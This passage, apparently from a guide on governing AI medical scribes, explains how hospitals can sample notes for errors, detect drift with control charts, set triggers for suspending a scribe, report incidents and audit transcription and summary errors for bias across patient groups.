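A drop in usage can mean that clinicians have given up on a scribe, but it can also mean that patients are refusing it or that a few heavy users are on holiday. High usage doesn't prove quality, since a doctor may like a tool that saves time but misses allergies. Downtime and failed notes matter mainly because a lost recording leaves the doctor to write the note from memory, but a system can also produce wrong notes while running without interruption.

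### Expert review and the number of notes it takes

To measure the error rate, the hospital has to pick notes at random and have clinicians check them against the audio. They should score both the draft and the final note. Errors in the draft show how well the software performs, and those that remain in the final note show how well clinicians review its work. This method misses anything the microphone didn't pick up, and it can't be used once the hospital has deleted the recording. It is also slow, and serious errors are rare enough that small samples reveal little about them.

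As in the acceptance test, finding no serious errors in 300 notes doesn't rule out a true error rate of about 1%, because a scribe with that rate would produce 300 clean notes in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the hospital's doctors sign 4,000 AI-drafted notes a month, there could be 40 serious errors a month.

Detecting a change takes even more notes. To compare two periods with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each period is approximately

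*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real change of that size, at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 notes.

| Rise in the serious-error rate | Notes needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
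| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 |

If checking a note against its recording takes 15 minutes, checking 1,140 notes takes 285 hours. The treating doctors could fill in UC Davis's 38-second form for the same notes in about 12 hours in total, but they would be working from memory and judging draft notes of their own visits.

### Small clinics and targeted samples

A clinic with three doctors who each see 50 patients a week would produce 96 AI-drafted notes a week if they started 64% of their notes from an AI draft, as the clinicians at Wisconsin did. To detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%, the clinic would have to check every AI-drafted note in two 12-week periods. If it checks ten notes a month instead, and 5% of notes contain a serious error, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one that month.

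A small clinic can still detect a large fall in accuracy. By the same formula, detecting a fall in coding accuracy from 79% to 35% would take about 16 diagnosis codes from before the change and 16 from after. To detect smaller changes, the clinic needs to pool its results with others. Twenty clinics that each review 57 notes can pool 1,140, provided they use the same software version and score errors in the same way. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe a model for this in radiology, where the American College of Radiology collects results from participating organisations and reports back to each of them. However, pooling can hide a problem at a single clinic, because a bad template there would barely change the average of twenty.

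Reviewers can find more errors per hour by focusing on notes that are likely to contain them, such as notes from visits where a doctor changed a drug, notes that nobody edited, and the first notes of new users. For example, a filter might select 200 of 1,000 notes and capture 30 of the 50 serious errors. Reviewers who read 100 of the selected notes would then find about 15 serious errors, compared with about five in 100 notes chosen at random from the full 1,000. The 15% error rate in the selected notes overstates the hospital's overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, reviewers also need a random sample of the remaining notes, and they must weight the two rates by each group's share of all notes (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%).

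Wisconsin turned to targeted review because manual review took too much time. Its coders spent 598 hours checking diagnosis documentation for only 20 clinicians, which is about one full-time job for the 15 weeks of that phase. The team then built a language model to assign diagnosis codes to each note, and sent a note to a coder when the model's codes differed too much from the doctor's. In an early validation on 200 notes, the overlap between the model's codes and the coders' averaged 0.54, where 1 means identical lists. The published *Novel Playbook* reports a correlation of 0.97 with professional coders. The two figures measure different things, and a high correlation doesn't require the codes to match. A model like this is good enough to choose which notes a coder reads first, but it would be a poor replacement for the coder.

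### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that chance variation should rarely cross, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. If doctors normally leave 14.9% of notes unedited and the hospital produces 400 notes a week, the standard deviation is √(0.149 × 0.851 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points. The hospital should look for the cause if a week falls below 9.6% or above 20.2%. Wisconsin charted usage this way during its first phase and set the lower limit at 48% of eligible notes.

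An ordinary control chart is slow to detect an increase in rare errors. With 100 reviewed notes a month and a normal error rate of 2%, the chart's upper limit is 6.2%, so seven errors trigger an alarm. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the chance of seven or more errors in any month is only 11%, and the hospital would wait nine months on average for an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart is faster because it includes errors from earlier months. Each month, the hospital adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts three, never letting the total fall below zero, and it investigates when the total reaches four. Monthly counts of 2, 5, 4 and 6 give totals of 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the hospital investigates in the fourth month even though no single month reached seven errors. With these settings, the hospital would detect a doubling after about four months on average. It would also have a false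 alarm every seven or eight years, compared with every twenty for the ordinary chart, but the faster detection seems well worth it.

False alarms become more likely as a hospital monitors more measures. If it tests 14 independent measures every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm each month is 51%. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance is about 4%.

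### The drift test at Wisconsin

The Wisconsin team used a difference-in-differences analysis to test whether a software or workflow change had altered the scribe's effect on clinicians' work. The analysis subtracts the change in visits without AI from the change in visits with it, because a busy fortnight could look like a software fault in a simple before-and-after comparison. If time in notes rose by 20 minutes a day with the scribe and by 15 minutes without it, only five minutes would count as drift.

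The analysis ran over a rolling two-week window and covered usage, time spent in notes and work outside normal hours. The team tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. A significant result led to an analysis of the cause and a discussion with the managers responsible.

Around the time the new template was introduced, time in notes rose by 0.43 hours (26 minutes) relative to visits without AI, and usage fell by 6.8 percentage points. The test didn't classify either change as significant drift, even though 26 minutes is more than the 21 minutes a day that the scribe saved in the later trial. With 20 clinicians and two weeks of data, the test could probably have missed the loss of the tool's entire benefit. It also didn't measure whether notes were correct, so the hospital needed coders to find the template fault.

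### How UCSF chose its measures

UCSF piloted its monitoring programme, the Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC), on AI scribes. *IMPACC Monitoring Framework* describes how staff collected candidate measures from published studies and sorted them into domains. A panel of AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and could suggest others. Measures advanced if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups decided which notes to sample, where the data would come from and how to analyse them, and the full panel reviewed the result.

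*Building Trust in AI Scribes* (Yazdany, Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) presents 14 measure concepts covering fairness, robustness, effects on workflow, value and clinicians' experience. UCSF provides the detailed specifications on request, so outsiders can't readily see which results would trigger action.

The feasibility cutoff sensibly excludes measures that nobody can collect, but it also favours data that the record system already produces. Expert review against audio is important but expensive, so a panel could easily rate it 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility and drop it. A hospital that copies the process should reserve a place for at least one direct measure of errors.

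The programme has already detected changes that no acceptance test would. Yazdany's slides from April 2026 show that the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, about 5%, and that UCSF is tracking whether doctors' editing changes over time. According to its *IMPACC News*, UCSF aims to replace periodic manual checks with continuous automated ones that refer problems to people under set criteria. Those people will need time to respond, but at the same workshop John Lee, an emergency physician and consultant, described post-deployment monitoring in practice as "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

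### Testing every update

Unlike either university, Canvas tests each change to Hyperscribe before releasing it. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring rubrics for the 823 cases, most of which came from real visits. Each candidate version writes ten notes per case, and software scores them against the rubrics. The rubrics took clinicians 919 hours, including training, but Canvas can reuse them. Testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing.

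The company also collected 107 comments from users between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%, and praise rose from 14% to 45%. Some comments led to repairs. After a doctor complained that the software had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own, engineers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and switched to another speech recognition service. Such complaints then became rare. Users also reported faults that the rubrics could not have found, such as being unable to stop a paused recording.

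These results come from a study led by Canvas employees, on one product and with enthusiastic early users. The shift in comments doesn't prove that errors became rarer, since the share of error reports also falls when satisfied users write more comments. Although the median score was 95%, a quarter of the notes in the last version tested still scored 80% or lower.

A hospital can't inspect a commercial vendor's next version without the vendor's permission, but it can replay the recordings from its acceptance test whenever the version changes. This test is small and can miss a modest decline, so the monthly review has to continue.

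### Triggers and responses

Joyce and colleagues recommend that, before deployment, health systems set safety thresholds and plan how to pause the tool and work without it. They also want separate teams to run and oversee the tool. For an AI scribe, the head of clinical documentation could monitor it, and a clinical safety officer could have the power to suspend it. The thresholds and deadlines below are examples.

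| Trigger | Response | Condition for resuming normal use |
|---|---|---|
| New software version or template | Replay the test recordings before release, or within two working days if the vendor gave no notice | No new serious errors, and scores within a set margin of the last accepted version |
| Edits, usage or failed notes outside the control limits | Review 50 notes from the affected clinics within five working days | An explanation, and no rise in errors |
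| Running total of serious errors reaches four | Limit the scribe to specialties with good results, and review more notes in the others | The error rate is back at its old level |
| Two clinicians report the same serious error within a week | Suspend the affected feature or specialty that day | The vendor's fix passes a retest |
| One patient's information appears in another patient's note | Suspend the scribe everywhere at once | The vendor has found and fixed the cause |

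The last trigger is realistic, since Shah and colleagues list "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that called for extended investigation. A single case justifies suspension because it breaches confidentiality and could put a wrong diagnosis or drug in two records, and because a hospital that doesn't know the cause can't tell which other notes are affected.

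Suspending an AI scribe has drawbacks too. Doctors who have come to rely on it may write worse notes on the first day without it, and clinics may run late. A hospital that already has templates, dictation software and some spare time in its appointment schedule will find it easier to suspend the scribe early.

After stopping the scribe, the hospital still has to correct errors already in the record. It first uses its per-encounter records to list every note the faulty version or template produced. If there are thousands, it narrows the list to notes where the fault could be dangerous, such as those from visits where the doctor stopped a drug. Clinicians check those notes against the audio if it still exists, and otherwise against prescriptions, letters and the patient's account. They add a dated correction instead of overwriting the original, because someone may need to know what an earlier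 doctor read. Anyone who received the wrong version in a letter needs the correction, and so does the patient if the error could have affected treatment.

### Reporting incidents

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has asked GPs to report every suspected AI inaccuracy. Reporting the errors a doctor catches is useful because the same software drafts notes for thousands of other doctors, some of whom won't notice them. One reader of Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* objected that he wouldn't report an error he had noticed in his own first draft, so he saw no reason to report the AI's. He has a point about spelling mistakes. A workable rule would send routine errors to the feedback button in the app and reserve the incident system for errors that reached a final note and could have caused harm, and for draft errors that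 would have been dangerous if the doctor had missed them.

Duke Health in North Carolina added an AI flag to its ordinary safety-reporting form, so staff don't need to learn a second system. According to Joyce and colleagues, when a report is flagged, a clinician who specialises in reviewing AI and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, alongside the people responsible for the tool. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy of each event, including near misses, and serious events go to the governance leadership. Dashboards show the number of events by severity, tool and location, adjusted for scale. The flag only works if the person reporting knows that AI was involved, and many patients and families, who often notice harm first, don't know that software wrote the note.

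In England, staff should report safety concerns through their local incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. NHS England also asks organisations to report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. However, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) confirmed in July that scribes that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician to review are not medical devices, so the local system is the main route for reporting concerns about them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to NHS leaders on the same day, told boards to make sure their reporting arrangements are clear and someone monitors the risks continuously.

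Few reports about AI scribes have reached the regulator. In 2025 the MHRA found none in its Yellow Card database. HSJ (2026) counted five in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, covering incorrect information, errors in saving files and concerns about consent. The journal also looked up the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England on the Yellow Card website and found only three, so a doctor who tried to report one of the other 20 had to find a separate form. The five reports are therefore very weak evidence of how often scribes cause problems. The MHRA added the missing suppliers after the journal asked about them.

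England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks across the health service without assigning blame, is investigating how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who is accountable for their safety. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, and HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported its start on 6 August. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is outpacing knowledge of the risks and that the routes for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal them. HSSIB has published no findings yet and expects to report in summer 2027. It may not exist in its present form by then, because the government plans to move its work into the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator, under clause 59 of the Health Bill. HSSIB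 (2026) expects the investigators to continue there as a separate unit.

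## Auditing for bias between groups of patients

An AI scribe can work well on average and badly for some patients. Suppose one patient in twenty has a speech disorder, and serious errors appear in 8% of these patients' notes but 2% of everyone else's. The hospital's overall error rate is then 2.3%. If that rate has been stable since launch, a control chart won't flag the problem, because it only detects changes. To find it, the hospital needs a bias audit, which measures errors separately for groups of patients defined by characteristics such as accent, language, age or speech disorder.

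### Where unequal errors come from

Speech recognition software tends to make more mistakes with kinds of speech that were rare in the recordings it was trained on. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training corpus in which only 4% of the speakers were Black. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. Speakers use "be" for something that happens repeatedly, so "my chest be hurting" describes a recurring pain. Software that "corrects" this to "my chest is hurting" removes the information that the pain recurs, which the doctor needs to know.

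Second-language speakers may pronounce words in ways the software has rarely processed, and some patients switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Speech disorders cause different problems. The researcher Allison Koenecke told Healthcare Brew (2024) that silence at the beginning or end of a recording seemed to make Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invent text. This fault could most affect patients who take a long time to start speaking.

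Short answers are also risky. The best system that Zolnoori's team tested had an average WER of 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, against 37% for utterances of more than eleven. The team attributed this mainly to diarisation, because the software often assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker. A patient who is in pain, or who speaks little English, may give mostly short answers.

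Diarisation gets harder when someone comes with the patient. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's. Dai and colleagues also report complaints about misgendered patients and confused names. Children, frail patients and people who need an interpreter rarely come alone, so diarisation errors affect them more. These errors may partly explain why AI notes were worse for children in the emergency department comparison described earlier, though children's voices could also be a cause.

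Even with a perfect transcript, the language model may drop a worry that sounds like small talk, or take a figure of speech literally.

### Tests of speech recognition

Zolnoori's team recorded nurses' home visits in New York and compared four speech recognition systems with careful manual transcripts. One system was too inaccurate to analyse further. The other three all had a higher median word error rate for Black patients.

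| System | White patients | Black patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general service | 33% | 50% | 0.016 |
| Amazon's medical service | 37% | 54% | 0.0012 |
| Whisper | 72% | 75% | 0.66 |

The team recruited 35 Black and White patients, but the 860 utterances it analysed came from only ten people, five in each group. One or two speakers who were hard to understand could have produced much of the gap. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, since utterances from the same person resemble one another. However, other studies have found a gap in the same direction, including earlier work by Koenecke that found error rates nearly twice as high for Black speakers.

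The software in that study is now old. A newer test, *Accents Still Confuse AI*, found that Whisper and a variant of it made significantly more errors for non-native speakers when transcribing clinical texts. Running the transcripts through GPT-4o, a general language model, recovered the lost accuracy. A scribe's own language model may correct some recognition errors in the same way. But a model that repairs a garbled drug name from context may insert the wrong drug, and a plausible wrong name is harder for a doctor to notice than gibberish.

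*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* describes a broader test of one commercial-style scribe, in which researchers produced versions of five consultation transcripts in seven voices. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.851) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) had a significant effect on the number of errors in the summaries. This is encouraging, but five scenarios are too few to rule out a modest difference. The researchers also kept the wording the same in every voice, so they tested pronunciation without the differences in grammar, hesitations or mixed languages that often accompany an accent.

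The same researchers tested the scribe on public recordings of people with speech disorders. It recognised the speech of people with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder almost perfectly, but did much worse with phonological impairment, a disorder in which people regularly swap or leave out sounds (p < 0.001). A hospital that put all its patients with speech disorders into one subgroup could miss this difference.

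### Interpreters

Over 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English, according to *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, and planted 20 mistakes in the interpreter's lines. They gave two commercial AI scribes recordings of the full consultations, including the original Spanish. Of the 20 mistakes, 11 appeared in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's.

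Mistakes in interpreting the patient were far more likely to reach the note than mistakes in interpreting the clinician.

| Interpreter's mistake | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| In the patient's speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In the clinician's speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one scene the patient said, in Spanish, that he didn't hear well and had ringing in his ear. The interpreter mentioned only the ringing, and scribe A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems". In another, the interpreter left "black stools" out of the doctor's question about bleeding. The patient answered no to the question he heard, and both scribes recorded that he had denied black stools. A reader of either note would think the doctor had ruled out a warning sign of internal bleeding.

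A doctor who speaks no Spanish would have made most of these mistakes too, since the interpreter would have been their only source. Scribe A recorded two symptoms that the interpreter left out, wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash. AI scribes might therefore improve interpreted visits if vendors made them compare what was said in the two languages and flag differences. The study was small, and the scribes date from August 2025.

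### Bias in the summary

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested whether language models handle the same facts differently depending on how a patient tells them. An AI model retold each of 1,000 medical exam questions in three voices: one clinical, one focused on money and work, and one that used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models then answered the questions. Their error rate rose from 36.5% with the clinical voice to 46.2% with the other two.

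One case involved a patient with frontotemporal dementia. Eight of eleven models chose the right diagnosis when the text read "no hallucinations". When the patient instead said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight of eleven chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

The experiment tested small models on diagnosis, not note-writing. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the researchers generated them with different settings, so the voice alone may not explain the whole gap. The gap halved when a model first rewrote the patient's story as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary. That rewriting is close to a scribe's normal job, so a scribe might protect some patients from a later reader's misunderstanding, but the models also introduced plausible but invented details when rewriting.

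Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries more directly by taking care records for 617 older people in London, making a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and having several models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health, described men's conditions more directly, and more often played down women's needs. Both models came out in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's products, but they show that a hospital can't assume one model is fair because a similar one is.

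Clinicians also introduce bias. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, signed. The share containing at least one term from a list of stigmatising words rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% after editing. Terms that clinicians added included "unreliable" and "poor historian". The totals are probably too high, because "control" made up about a third of the matches in the drafts and is often harmless, as in "blood pressure control". The comparison pools all patients, so it can't show whether clinicians added these words more often for some groups.

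### Missing evidence on finished notes

None of these experiments measured how often serious errors remain in signed notes for different groups of real patients. Zolnoori's team scored transcripts, Rabotin's team scored draft notes from scripted visits, and Singh's team scored exam answers. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, observes that most published studies of scribes cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits.

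The missing measurement matters because a gap in transcript accuracy between groups could shrink or grow before a doctor signs the note. In Anderson's simulation, fewer than a fifth of potentially important transcript errors reached the note. A doctor may also check more carefully after a difficult conversation. But a doctor who struggled to understand the patient is less able to notice the scribe's errors.

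According to the framework, notes written without AI already differ between groups, with clinicians more likely to describe minority patients in stigmatising terms. An audit should therefore compare the gap in AI-assisted notes with the gap in notes that the same clinicians write unaided. If clinicians omit symptoms twice as often for patients who need an interpreter as for other patients, and the scribe does so 1.5 times as often, withdrawing the scribe would widen the gap.

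### CHAI's three fairness metrics

CHAI provides the most specific limits available. Its testing framework includes three measures of equal performance, all of which depend on the accuracy of the transcript.

| Metric | Calculation | Suggested limit | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic Word Error Parity | Highest subgroup WER − lowest subgroup WER | At most 0.10 | Fix the problem and retest before continued use |
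| Gender and Accent Error Gap | The same subtraction, across gender, dialect and accent groups | At most 0.15 | Pause expansion to the affected patients and start a fix |
| Demographic Transcription Equity Rate | Lowest subgroup accuracy ÷ highest subgroup accuracy | At least 0.90 | Review and fix before relying on transcripts for that group |

CHAI describes these limits as practical guardrails and accepts that no universal cutoff exists, but the limits for the first two metrics conflict. Both metrics use the same calculation and cover accent, so a gap of 0.12 between two accents fails one and passes the other.

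A more serious problem appears when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose one group has a WER of 0.05 and another has 0.14:

- The gap is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09, which is within both the 0.10 and the 0.15 limits.
- The accuracy ratio is (1 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.86 / 0.95 = 0.905, which is above 0.90.

The scribe meets all three limits, yet its error rate is 2.8 times as high for the second group as for the first (0.14 / 0.05). For every 1,000 words spoken, it gets 140 wrong for patients in the second group and 50 for those in the first.

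The three limits also amount to a single test when a hospital applies them to the same groups, because any scribe that passes the third must pass the other two. The third limit requires an accuracy ratio of at least 0.90. If the better-served group has a WER of *w*, the other group's WER can be at most 0.10 + 0.9*w*. The gap is then at most 0.10 × (1 − *w*), which never exceeds 0.10.

The same formula allows the worse-served group 0.9 + 0.1/*w* times as many errors as the better-served group, where *w* is the better-served group's WER. That ratio is 1.2 when *w* is 0.33, 2.9 when it is 0.05, and 10.9 when it is 0.01. The limits therefore permit a larger relative gap between groups as speech recognition improves.

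### Better measures

CHAI asks hospitals to report the ratio of the two WERs but sets no limit on it. Adding a limit would catch the example above, though a ratio can mislead too. Applied to the medians from Zolnoori's study, the measures give the following results:

| Comparison | Gap | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (0.05 and 0.14) | 0.09 | 0.905 | 2.8 |
| Amazon's general service (0.33 and 0.50) | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
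| Whisper (0.72 and 0.75) | 0.03 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

Whisper has the lowest error ratio because it transcribed almost everyone badly. A ratio near 1 is of little use unless each group's accuracy also meets a minimum standard. The Amazon service has a lower ratio than the worked example but a larger gap, with 170 extra errors per 1,000 words compared with 90. A hospital needs to see the error ratio, the gap and each group's error rate together.

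Even together, these figures don't show which words were wrong. In Zolnoori's study, the Amazon services' error rates for medical terms were higher for White patients, the opposite of the overall pattern. There were only 21 such terms, so this may be due to chance, but it shows that the group with the worse WER doesn't necessarily have the more dangerous transcripts.

For this reason the main comparison should use errors in notes, graded by potential harm. Suppose reviewers read 100 notes from each of two groups and find 40 minor and 4 serious errors in the first, and 40 minor and 12 serious errors in the second. The second group has only about 1.2 times as many errors in total, but three times as many serious ones. Reporting serious errors separately avoids the need to choose an arbitrary weight for combining them with minor ones. A hospital could count each serious error as ten minor ones,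 for example, which gives a ratio of 2, but a different weight would give a different ratio.

Each ratio also needs a confidence interval. If 5 of 100 notes in one group and 10 of 100 in another contain a serious error, the ratio is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. A hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the second group might face more than five times the first group's risk. With 300 notes per group and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 3.6.

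To prevent a small audit from making it easier for the scribe to pass, the hospital can choose the largest ratio of error rates it would tolerate, say 2, and pass the scribe only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. If both groups truly have a 5% rate of serious errors, the hospital would need about 620 notes from each group for the scribe to have an 80% chance of passing. Few hospitals will manage this for more than two or three groups.

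### Choosing groups and finding out who belongs to them

A hospital should choose which groups to compare based on the patients it serves and the causes of transcription errors it already knows about. Interpreter bookings show which languages matter locally, and diagnosis codes can identify patients with conditions that affect speech, such as stroke or Parkinson's disease. Patients and clinicians from the affected groups should help choose the groups. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, recommend that any audit include research with patients and clinicians, diverse medical recordings and measures beyond WER.

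The audit should also check for differences between clinicians' accents. If the scribe makes more errors transcribing one doctor's accent, those errors can affect every patient that doctor sees. In the seven-voice test, omissions were slightly more common for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Medical records usually contain a patient's age, sex and preferred language, and often their ethnicity, but ethnicity is a poor guide to how someone speaks. The best way to find out about accent and dialect is to ask the patient a short, voluntary question, such as which languages they grew up speaking. Software that guesses a patient's background from their voice would be a bad substitute, because it could be less accurate for some groups and would create sensitive data that patients had not agreed to provide.

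Some problems affect only patients who have two characteristics in combination. Suppose a hospital audits four groups of equal size: younger and older patients, with and without a strong accent. Serious errors affect 16% of notes for older patients with an accent and 4% of notes for everyone else. Comparing patients by accent alone or by age alone gives 10% against 4%, which understates the fourfold difference.

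Testing every combination is impractical, however. Five accents, three age bands and two sexes make 30 combinations. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 430 notes per combination, so the hospital would have to review 12,900 notes. It should instead choose a few combinations in advance for a clinical reason, such as older patients who use an interpreter, and treat any others it notices as candidates for the next audit.

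The precision of an audit depends on the number of people sampled as well as the number of notes. If the correlation between utterances from the same speaker is just 0.05, the 860 utterances from ten people in Zolnoori's study carry about as much information as 164 independent ones. An audit should spread its notes across many patients and doctors, and its confidence intervals should account for repeated notes from the same person.

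### Scripted and real speech

In scripted visits, speakers from different groups can say the same things, including the traps from the acceptance test, so any difference in the notes must come from the voices or from chance. But reading a script removes much of what makes real speech hard to transcribe. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites work in which speech recognition did substantially worse on telephone and video conversations than on read speech, especially with responses such as "Mmm" and "Okay".

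Scripts based on one country's consultations can also be unrealistic in another. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, compared simulated consultations from Western datasets with research on how Indian patients and doctors talk. Consultations in Indian government hospitals last about two minutes, relatives often speak for the patient, and staff interrupt. The Western conversations were so different that translating them into Hindi wouldn't make a realistic test. The team found only one dataset of real Indian consultations, with 162 recordings, and it isn't public.

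A better method is to give each speaker the facts of a case and let them tell the story in their own words, with a relative or interpreter where that is usual. The hospital should then add recordings of real visits, made with the patient's agreement. Patients who use an interpreter may also be sicker and have longer notes, so the hospital has to compare similar patients, for example those seen in the same specialty and type of visit. Patients who refuse recording won't be in the sample, so the hospital should also check whether some groups refuse more often.

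For the language model, the hospital can adapt Rickman's method by changing only the patient's gender, name or style of speech in a transcript and comparing the resulting notes. This uses a standard called counterfactual fairness:

P(Ŷ_A←a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_A←a′ = y | A = a, X = x), for every possible output y

Here Ŷ is the output, A is the characteristic under test, X is everything else about the patient, and the arrow marks the value that the tester gives to A. When A is gender, each possible note should be equally likely whichever gender the transcript gives the patient. As in the acceptance test, the hospital must generate several notes from each version of the transcript before it blames a difference on gender. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to discharge summaries.

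Some vendors accept a transcript directly, which makes this test easy. For the rest, the hospital has to record both versions.

### Making the scoring fair

The people and programs that score an audit can introduce their own bias. Zolnoori's team found that outside transcription services had a WER of 14% on the team's recordings, partly because they misinterpreted words. An audit that used such transcripts as its reference could count the transcriber's errors against the scribe, or miss errors that both made. At least one transcriber should know the dialect or language well.

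Automated scoring tools also need to be tested for bias. Before comparing any summaries, Rickman ran the original pairs of records through three programs that rate the tone of a text. One gave significantly different scores to records that were identical except for gender, so Rickman dropped it.

Graders must also apply one standard to every group. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and asked AI reviewers to confirm possible errors in the notes. One reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 possible errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. If one team graded the notes of English speakers and a stricter team graded those of Spanish speakers, the audit could find a large gap where none existed. Each grader should therefore score notes from every group, without knowing the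 patient's group where the content allows.

Put together, a complete requirement could look like this. The numbers are examples.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Responsible | The deployer's head of clinical documentation runs the audit, and a panel that includes patients approves the groups |
| Measure | Serious errors in draft and final notes, WER, and editing time for each group, before launch, every year and after major updates |
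| Threshold | The 95% interval for the ratio of serious errors lies wholly below 2, and every group meets the hospital's ordinary accuracy standard |
| Action | If the lower end of the interval is above 1 and the upper end is 2 or more, restrict use for that group until a retest; if the result is merely uncertain, review more notes |
| Evidence | Group definitions, recordings or scripts, scores, software version, decisions and retest results |

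Editing time belongs in the table because some doctors might have to correct more of the scribe's errors to make the final notes equally accurate for every group of patients. That extra work would fall on the clinics whose patients the software transcribes least accurately.

### Fixing a gap and retesting

The remedy depends on the stage that caused the gap. If the transcript is poor for patients who speak quietly, a closer microphone may be enough. If relatives' symptoms keep entering the patient's history, the vendor needs to improve diarisation, and in the meantime the doctor can name the speaker aloud. A commentary on nursing scribes that is also called *Beyond Time Saved* says that further training of the model can sometimes reduce errors with a dialect or accent, but deployers can't correct its original training data themselves. The contract therefore needs to require the vendor to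 act on audit results.

When the software is unreliable for a patient's speech, Elsayed recommends offering another way to write the note until the problem is fixed. A hospital should base this decision on evidence about the software and ask the patient. Turning the scribe off for everyone with a foreign accent would deny some patients a useful tool because of how they sound.

The retest should use new recordings, since a vendor could tune its software to the old ones. It should also check that the gap closed because the worse-served group's notes improved, not because the other group's notes got worse. When Singh's team told models to ignore how patients described their symptoms, the gap shrank by 14%, but only because accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the clinical voice while it barely changed for the others.

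### Small groups and private data

A hospital can protect patients in small groups without calculating a ratio, though many hospitals will object that their groups are too small to audit. A clinic with six patients who have had a laryngectomy (removal of the voice box), for example, will never have 620 of their notes, so a ratio for them would be meaningless. It can instead check every one of their notes against the recording, or test the scribe on a sample of each patient's speech before relying on it.

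Larger groups of patients who are still scattered across many hospitals need a shared test. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test scribes for bias across accents, languages, gender and cultures, and to publish the results. A central body could recruit hundreds of speakers of a dialect that each hospital hears once a week. Jaiswal's team also calls for a public benchmark in India, because interviews with four organisations that build or deploy scribes there showed that each used its own private data and measures. Each deployer would still need a small local check, because a shared test can't cover a hospital's own rooms, templates and doctors.

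The privacy objection is stronger. An audit collects patients' ethnicity, disability and language alongside recordings of their medical conversations, and Elsayed warns that a voice alone can identify someone. In a small town, "speaks Tigrinya and has Parkinson's disease" may describe only one person. Patients who have experienced discrimination also have reason to ask what else a hospital might do with this data.

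But without the data, the hospital would not learn whether one group's notes were worse. It can reduce the intrusion by running most tests of accent and dialect with paid volunteers, which requires no patient records. When it needs real patients, it can make the questions voluntary, let graders identify patients only by a code, store the key to the codes separately, and publish no results for very small groups. Patients' answers should not affect their care, except that the scribe should stay off if a patient asks.

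## Clinician review and sign-off

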